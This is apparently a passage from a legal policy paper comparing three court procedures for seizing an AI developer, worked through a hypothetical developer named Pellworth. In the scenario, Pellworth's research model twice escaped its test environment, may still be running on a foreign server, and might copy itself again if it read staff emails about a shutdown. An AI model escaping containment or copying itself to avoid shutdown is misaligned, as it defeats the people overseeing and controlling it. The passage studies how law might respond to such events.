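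The main difficulty with conservatorship is ending it. A bank is sound again when it has enough capital, but there is no agreed sign that an AI developer has become safe, and officials who controlled a powerful model might find reasons to keep it. The government put Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into conservatorship in September 2008 and still controlled them more than 15 years later. The FRONTIER Act's rules for emergency orders offer a partial answer. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk has passed. A conservatorship could follow the same rules and also have a fixed end date.

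Taking custody of one model would be enough for Marlow, and for Pellworth if its managers cooperate. Officials would copy the files to a secure site, remove them from the developer's machines and leave the rest of the business running. They could also encrypt the files and divide the password between the developer and the custodian, so that neither could run the model alone. This would make the government less tempted to use the model itself. Any compensation would also be smaller than for seizing the whole company. If the model earned $1 billion a month in profit, three months in custody would cost the developer about $3 billion, a small fraction of the company's price.

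Officials who took custody of a model could not be certain that they had every copy, and a developer that kept its training data, methods and staff might build a similar model within months. Custody would therefore mostly gain the government time, and it would have to come with a ban on training a replacement. Defying that ban would be a useful trigger for conservatorship because it would be easy to detect. If Pellworth started training again, its electricity use would show it, and the government could ask for a conservator on evidence almost as clear as an unpaid debt.

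## A court procedure for seizing an AI developer, worked through

Pellworth, the invented developer whose research model twice escaped its test environment, is a good test of how a court might handle a seizure. Suppose the company is worth $300 billion, has $20 billion in cash and owes very little. Its managers say they have deleted every stray copy of the model, but officials believe one is still running on a rented server abroad. The managers refuse to stop the original because they think it is close to a breakthrough.

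The government has two main pieces of evidence. Pellworth's computer logs, submitted with its incident report, show both escapes. A classified intelligence report describes network traffic from the foreign server that resembles the model's. If Pellworth's engineers could read that report, they would say the traffic comes from an ordinary product built on the same code.

Suppose also that Congress has passed a law for taking control of developers that lose control of a dangerous model and won't fix the problem. The necessary officials all approve the step on Tuesday, March 2, 2027. What happens next depends on which of three procedures Congress chose:

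- **A** copies Title II, with a finding about lost control in place of the finding about default.
- **B** lets officials take over at once and gives Pellworth 30 days to sue, as in the House bill. It borrows the conservator from the Treasury's 2009 draft, because Pellworth is solvent.
- **C** has a judge issue a short order without hearing from Pellworth, then hold a full hearing within a week.

| Date in 2027 | A: Title II copied | B: officials act first | C: short court order first |
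|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, March 2, 5 p.m. | The Secretary notifies Pellworth | A conservator takes over the offices and data centers and stops the model | The government applies to a judge without telling Pellworth |
| Tuesday, March 2, 6 p.m. | The court receives the sealed petition | The government announces the seizure | The judge reads the sworn evidence |
| Tuesday, March 2, 9 p.m. | Pellworth's lawyers prepare | Pellworth's directors look for lawyers | Inspectors arrive with an order to stop the model and freeze its files |
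| Wednesday, March 3 | Closed hearing; the receiver takes over by 6 p.m. unless the judge refuses | The conservator meets the staff | Pellworth gets the unclassified evidence |
| Friday, March 5 | The receiver looks for buyers | Pellworth sues | The court's own expert starts testing the model |
| Tuesday, March 9 | Liquidation continues | The government gathers its records | The judge rules after a two-day hearing |
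| Friday, April 2 | Last day to appeal | The lawsuit continues | If the government won, a conservator runs Pellworth |
| Monday, June 7 | No deadline for the appeals court | The lawsuit continues | The conservatorship ends unless the judge renews it |
| Friday, October 8 | The same | The judge rules | – |

The October date is a guess based on TikTok's challenge to the 2024 law that required its Chinese owner to sell it. The parties proposed a schedule on May 17, 2024, and the D.C. Circuit ruled on December 6, according to a later order in the case, *TikTok Inc. v. Merrick Garland*. That took 203 days, and there was no trial. If Pellworth's lawsuit reached the same stage on March 19 and moved at the same pace, the ruling would come on October 8. United Western, the Colorado savings bank, waited more than two years for its ruling.

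Procedure A fails to achieve its own purpose because Pellworth learns of the petition at 5 p.m. on Tuesday and keeps control of its computers for 25 hours, until the receiver arrives at 6 p.m. on Wednesday. If the model's files take up 1,500 gigabytes, someone at Pellworth could copy them in 20 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

### The Merrills' case for acting first

In his testimony to the House committee, Merrill traced most of Title II's constitutional problems to the decision to have a judge review a seizure before it happens instead of afterward. He thinks advance review can protect people better when there is time for a normal trial, but a possible panic leaves no time for one.

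If judicial review comes after the seizure, Congress has no reason to limit it. The receiver can take over quietly and immediately stop creditors from collecting. Everyone affected then hears about the seizure and can sue. Merrill argues that this would resolve the due process and Article III objections and remove any need for a gag rule. He also thinks the government would benefit, because opponents of a seizure under the present law would raise these objections to delay it. The published article by Merrill and his coauthor adds that Congress should tighten the wording on when Title II applies instead of bankruptcy. Reviewing seizures afterward would not address the complaint that officials can treat similar companies differently.

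Merrill concedes that a court would probably "be reluctant to unwind the process" once a receiver was in place. The 2013 draft describes the right to sue under the Treasury's original plan as symbolically important but of "little practical impact". Merrill values that right mainly as a deterrent.

That deterrent is probably weaker for AI developers than for banks. The FDIC closes banks regularly and has to keep its reputation with judges. Officials might seize an AI developer once in a decade, and some of them could be out of office before the ruling. But the risk of having to pay compensation for a $300 billion company might worry them more than a judge's criticism.

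Under Procedure B, officials would also face the question of why they did not go to a judge first, which rarely comes up with banks. Courts excuse the lack of an earlier hearing in an emergency, but a judge can sign a search warrant within hours. If officials had spent two weeks collecting approvals to seize Pellworth, they would struggle to explain why they had no time to ask a judge.

### What the Treasury recommended in 2018

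The Treasury Department (2018) reviewed Title II and accepted much of the criticism. It wanted to keep the law for extraordinary cases but let the court review all seven of the Secretary's findings, still under the arbitrary and capricious test. It also gave Congress two ways to deal with the 24-hour deadline.

The first was close to the Merrills' proposal, with 30 days to sue after the seizure and no deadline or duty of secrecy for the court. Congress could also lift the ban on suspending a receivership during an appeal, so judges could use their ordinary powers to protect the company while they considered the case.

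The second option kept the 24-hour hearing and strengthened the appeal. The appeals court would consider every issue afresh, and the company could raise new arguments. The department thought even a hurried hearing might stop a clear abuse of power, although it considered such abuse extremely unlikely.

The second option helps less than it appears to. The department suggested lifting the ban on suspensions only as part of the first option, so the FDIC could apparently keep selling the company while the appeals court heard the case. The court would reconsider the judge's ruling from scratch but would still defer to the Secretary's findings.

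According to American Banker, Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC during the 2008 crisis, called the added hurdles "not necessary" but described the report as a whole as balanced and thoughtful. Congress has adopted neither option. In Pellworth's case, the second option would improve the appeal but still leave the 25 hours in which someone could copy the model.

### A short order, then a full hearing

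Procedure C is based on powers that federal judges already have. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing from the other side if sworn facts show that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before it could be heard. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for good cause.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 is even closer. It lets a company that alleges theft of its trade secrets ask a judge to seize property, including computer files, without warning the suspected thief. The company must show that the suspect would destroy, move or hide the material if warned. The court takes custody of what is seized and must hold a hearing within seven days unless the people affected agree to a later date. Anyone harmed by a wrongful seizure can sue for damages. Congress has therefore accepted that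 computer files can disappear too quickly for a hearing before the seizure, and that a full hearing can follow within a week.

The first order against Pellworth would be limited to urgent measures. It would stop the model, forbid anyone to copy or delete its files, and let inspectors in. The managers would keep their jobs, and the rest of the business would continue. Because Pellworth would be absent, professional rules would require the government's lawyers to tell the judge facts that hurt their own case, including Pellworth's claim that it has deleted every copy.

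At the full hearing, the government would have to show that its account was more likely true than not. If it succeeded, the judge could appoint a conservator for 90 days. The order would lapse on the evening of March 9 if the judge had not ruled by then, but the judge could extend it in writing by up to one week.

This brings a judge into Pellworth's case much sooner than the FRONTIER Act would, since a halt under that bill could last 45 days without one. But four hours may be too slow if files are already leaving the company. Congress could add a shorter version of ARI's 72-hour order to Procedure C, such as a 12-hour freeze for when officials cannot reach a judge in time.

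### Reasons for secrecy

Title II keeps the petition secret from lenders but not from the company. Pellworth's case calls for nearly the opposite, because the people who could copy the model or delete the logs work for the company.

| Reason for silence | Who should not know | How long it justifies silence about Pellworth |
|---|---|---|
| A run by lenders | Lenders and the public | Not at all, since Pellworth has plenty of cash and little debt |
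| Copying of the model | Managers and staff | Until inspectors control the files, about four hours |
| Destruction of evidence | Managers and staff | Until inspectors have copied the logs, perhaps a day |
| Departure of staff | Staff | Until officials can promise to keep paying them, a day at most |
| A search for the copy abroad | Whoever controls the server | Days or weeks, but only about the search |

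Pellworth's shareholders might rush to sell, but they would sell to other investors, so the company would not have to pay them. A developer that had borrowed heavily to build data centers could face something more like a bank run. A few days of silence might be justified for that company, although a conservator who kept paying the lenders on time would remove much of the danger.

The risk that the model will be copied is the strongest reason for secrecy, and it applies for the shortest time. If the model can read staff messages, an email about the shutdown might lead it to copy itself again. This reason no longer applies once inspectors control the machines, although they may need more than four hours to find every machine that matters.

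Secrecy does little to keep staff from leaving. Engineers will notice inspectors in the building, and rumors may drive them away faster than an announcement that their pay and shares are safe would.

None of this supports a criminal ban on telling the public that the case exists. Under Procedure C, the government and the court would keep quiet until the inspectors arrived, and then Pellworth could say what it liked about the order. But the judge could seal the address of the foreign server for two weeks at a time if officials showed they were still searching.

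### Evidence the company cannot see

The intelligence report is harder to handle because officials would want to show it to the judge but withhold it from Pellworth. Two cases about Chinese-owned companies show how far courts have gone on this question.

In March 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, stopped construction. The President then ordered Ralls to sell. The law gave the committee up to 75 days and the President another 15, and it barred courts from reviewing the President's actions or findings. Ralls met with the committee and submitted evidence, but it never saw the evidence against it.

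The D.C. Circuit (2014), the Washington appeals court that would also hear Pellworth's appeal, ruled for Ralls anyway. Due process required notice of the planned action, access to the unclassified evidence behind it, and a chance to rebut that evidence, according to a summary of the decision by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2014). Meetings were not enough because Ralls "never had the opportunity to tailor its submission" to the government's concerns. The court did not require the government to hand over classified material. Mondaq reports that the government later produced unclassified documents.

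Under *Ralls*, Pellworth should get the government's analysis of the logs but probably not the intelligence report. The decision leaves open how fast the government must hand over evidence in an emergency. The process in that case could last 90 days, so the judges had no reason to say whether one day would be enough.

In TikTok's case, the government filed classified evidence and gave the company a redacted version. TikTok objected and, as a fallback, asked the court to appoint a special master, an outside expert who helps a judge with a difficult part of a case. Lawfare reported that TikTok thought this could reduce the unfairness of evidence it couldn't see. The D.C. Circuit (2024) accepted the classified filing but upheld the law on the public record alone, and it dismissed the request for a special master as moot.

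The Supreme Court also upheld the law without using the classified evidence. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this. "Efforts to inject secret evidence into judicial proceedings present obvious constitutional concerns," he wrote, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Classified Evidence in the Tiktok Case* (2025). So neither court decided whether the government can win a case against a company using evidence the company never sees.

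The judges in the TikTok case could avoid the question because they had a large record of other evidence. The government had negotiated with TikTok at length, and Congress had considered the company before passing the law. The case against Pellworth, by contrast, would be a few days old. The government would have one advantage, since the D.C. Circuit has held that a regulator can revoke a company's license before a security risk materializes. But that case concerned a telephone company controlled by the Chinese state, and a judge might demand more evidence before letting the government take over an American firm.

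A careful judge would rely on the logs as far as possible. They show two escapes, which is probably enough for the first order. A 90-day conservatorship might depend on whether a copy is running abroad, in which case the judge would need the secret report.

Courts have some ways to test such evidence. In lawsuits by prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, lawyers with security clearances read classified files in secure rooms but could not discuss them with their clients. That would only partly help Pellworth, because a lawyer might not recognize traffic from an ordinary product that an engineer could identify at once. In criminal cases, judges can approve an unclassified summary in place of a classified document. Here the summary might give only the dates and volume of the traffic, which Pellworth's engineers could compare with their own records.

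A judge can also appoint an independent expert. An expert with a clearance could run Pellworth's model and its ordinary product side by side and see which one produces traffic like that in the report. This seems the best of the three tools for a technical dispute, but clearances often take months and the hearing is six days away. Congress would have to set up a list of cleared lawyers and experts in advance and bar the removal of anyone on it during a case. The executive branch grants clearances, so without that rule it would be choosing its opponent's lawyers.

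### What a judge could decide in a day

A judge could settle several facts about Pellworth in one day. Its training records would show whether the law covers it. The logs would show the two escapes, and Pellworth could hardly dispute its own logs. The managers could say under oath whether they would stop the model. If they agreed to stop it, an inspector could watch them do it.

A judge could not decide in a day how likely the model is to cause a disaster. Tests of a model's abilities can take days, and the results depend partly on how skillfully the testers prompt it. One honest expert might put the risk at 1 percent and another at 30 percent. When the Treasury Department discussed a proposed new bankruptcy chapter for financial firms, it warned that judges might struggle to decide quickly whether a step was necessary for financial stability, and suggested that they defer to the Federal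 Reserve. Deferring to an agency that oversees AI would be riskier, because none has the Federal Reserve's independence.

Two of the department's other ideas would transfer better to AI cases. It endorsed bills under which the Chief Justice would choose at least ten bankruptcy judges in advance, and it proposed that those judges join planning exercises. Judges on a similar list for AI cases could learn beforehand what a model's logs look like and how inspectors freeze its files. The department also wanted a firm to count as "likely" to default only if it was likely to do so within 90 days at most. A similar time limit would give a judge in Pellworth's case a narrower question than whether the model might ever do harm.

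The judge also needs less certainty for a mild order than for a drastic one. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, and stopping the model for a week would cost Pellworth $50 million. The pause is worth its cost if it has more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing the disaster. If liquidating Pellworth would destroy $60 billion of value, liquidation would need more than a 60 percent chance of preventing the disaster. After a day of evidence, a judge might be confident that the pause meets its threshold without knowing whether liquidation comes anywhere near 60 percent.

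These numbers are invented, and courts don't decide cases by such a formula. The reasoning is also dangerous, because if officials imagine a large enough disaster, even a tiny probability would justify pausing any developer they chose. The first order should therefore require evidence of a specific event, such as an escape or a theft. The logs provide that evidence in Pellworth's case, but the government would have none against Orrin, the developer that refused a military contract.

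### Undoing a seizure

Suppose the traffic really did come from Pellworth's ordinary product, and a court eventually says so.

Under Procedure A, the appeals court might reach that conclusion after the receiver had sold the research division to one company and the data centers to another. The buyers would have paid in good faith, so Pellworth's shareholders could at best hope for compensation.

Pellworth's owners would have a stronger takings claim than TikTok did. TikTok argued that the 2024 law took its property by making its American business worthless. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because the law required a sale rather than a confiscation and TikTok still had its brand, users and code to sell. In Pellworth's case, the receiver, not the owners, would decide what to sell and to whom.

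Procedure B would be easier to reverse than a bank seizure if the conservator kept the company intact. Pellworth has no deposits to move back, and a judge could order the conservator to return its offices, computers and files in a day. Congress could keep reversal possible by forbidding the conservator to sell major assets or cancel employees' shares before the court ruled. With $20 billion in cash, Pellworth could probably wait for the ruling, which a failing bank can't always do.

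Some losses would be permanent. By October, competitors would have gained seven months on Pellworth, and many of its best researchers might work for them. Officials who had studied the company's methods would still know them. Pellworth might never find out if they had copied the model for the government's own use.

After one week under Procedure C, Pellworth would have lost some research time and shown inspectors information it wanted to keep private. It would still have its managers and most of its staff. The damage would be greater if the judge approved the conservatorship and an appeals court later reversed the decision, so the company should be able to ask for the conservatorship to be suspended during the appeal.

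### The three procedures scored

Procedure B also raises a First Amendment problem unrelated to secrecy. TikTok had offered, as part of a security agreement, to let the government shut its platform down temporarily. The D.C. Circuit thought a sale was the better solution, partly because involving the government in the daily operations of a major communications platform would raise its own First Amendment questions. If Pellworth also ran a popular chatbot, a conservator appointed by officials would control what the chatbot told millions of people for seven months. An order covering only one research model would mostly avoid this problem.

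The scores below are judgments about Pellworth's case, and they assume that the conservators in B and C keep paying creditors on time.

| Test | A: Title II copied | B: officials act first | C: short court order first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due process | Weak: one rushed hearing, and none for shareholders | Fair: a full hearing, but months later | Good: a full hearing within a week or two |
| Article III | Weak: the petition succeeds if the judge is slow | Good: an ordinary lawsuit | Good: the order lapses if the judge is slow |
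| First Amendment | Weak: prison for disclosing the case | Fair: no ban, but officials may control a chatbot | Good: a few hours of official silence |
| Uniform bankruptcy laws | Fair: the rule applies, and Title II would probably pass | Good: probably not a bankruptcy law | Good: the same |
| Taking property without payment | Weak: shareholders lose the company | Fair: they lose control of it for months | Good at first, fair if a conservator follows |
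| Speed of control | Weak: 25 hours after Pellworth finds out | Good: immediate | Fair: four hours, before Pellworth finds out |
| Reversibility | Weak | Fair | Good at first, fair if a conservator follows |
| Safety if the court is slow | Good: the seizure goes ahead | Good: the seizure continues | Weak: the model may restart |

Procedure C does best on the constitutional tests, but the last row shows a serious weakness. If the expert needed three weeks to tell whether the foreign traffic came from the model, the order would lapse on March 16 and Pellworth could restart its research. Congress could let the judge extend the order more often, but each extension would make C more like B, with the company under restrictions for months before anyone had proved the case against it. As a compromise, Congress could let the judge keep only the research model switched off during further extensions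 and lift the restrictions on the rest of the company.

Procedure B is better if the managers are the danger, for instance if they are helping a foreign government steal the model. Inspectors with a court order might then fail to find every copy, because the people who knew where the copies were would be hiding them. But officials with strong evidence of this could probably persuade a judge in an evening to appoint a conservator from the start, and the full hearing could still take place a week later.
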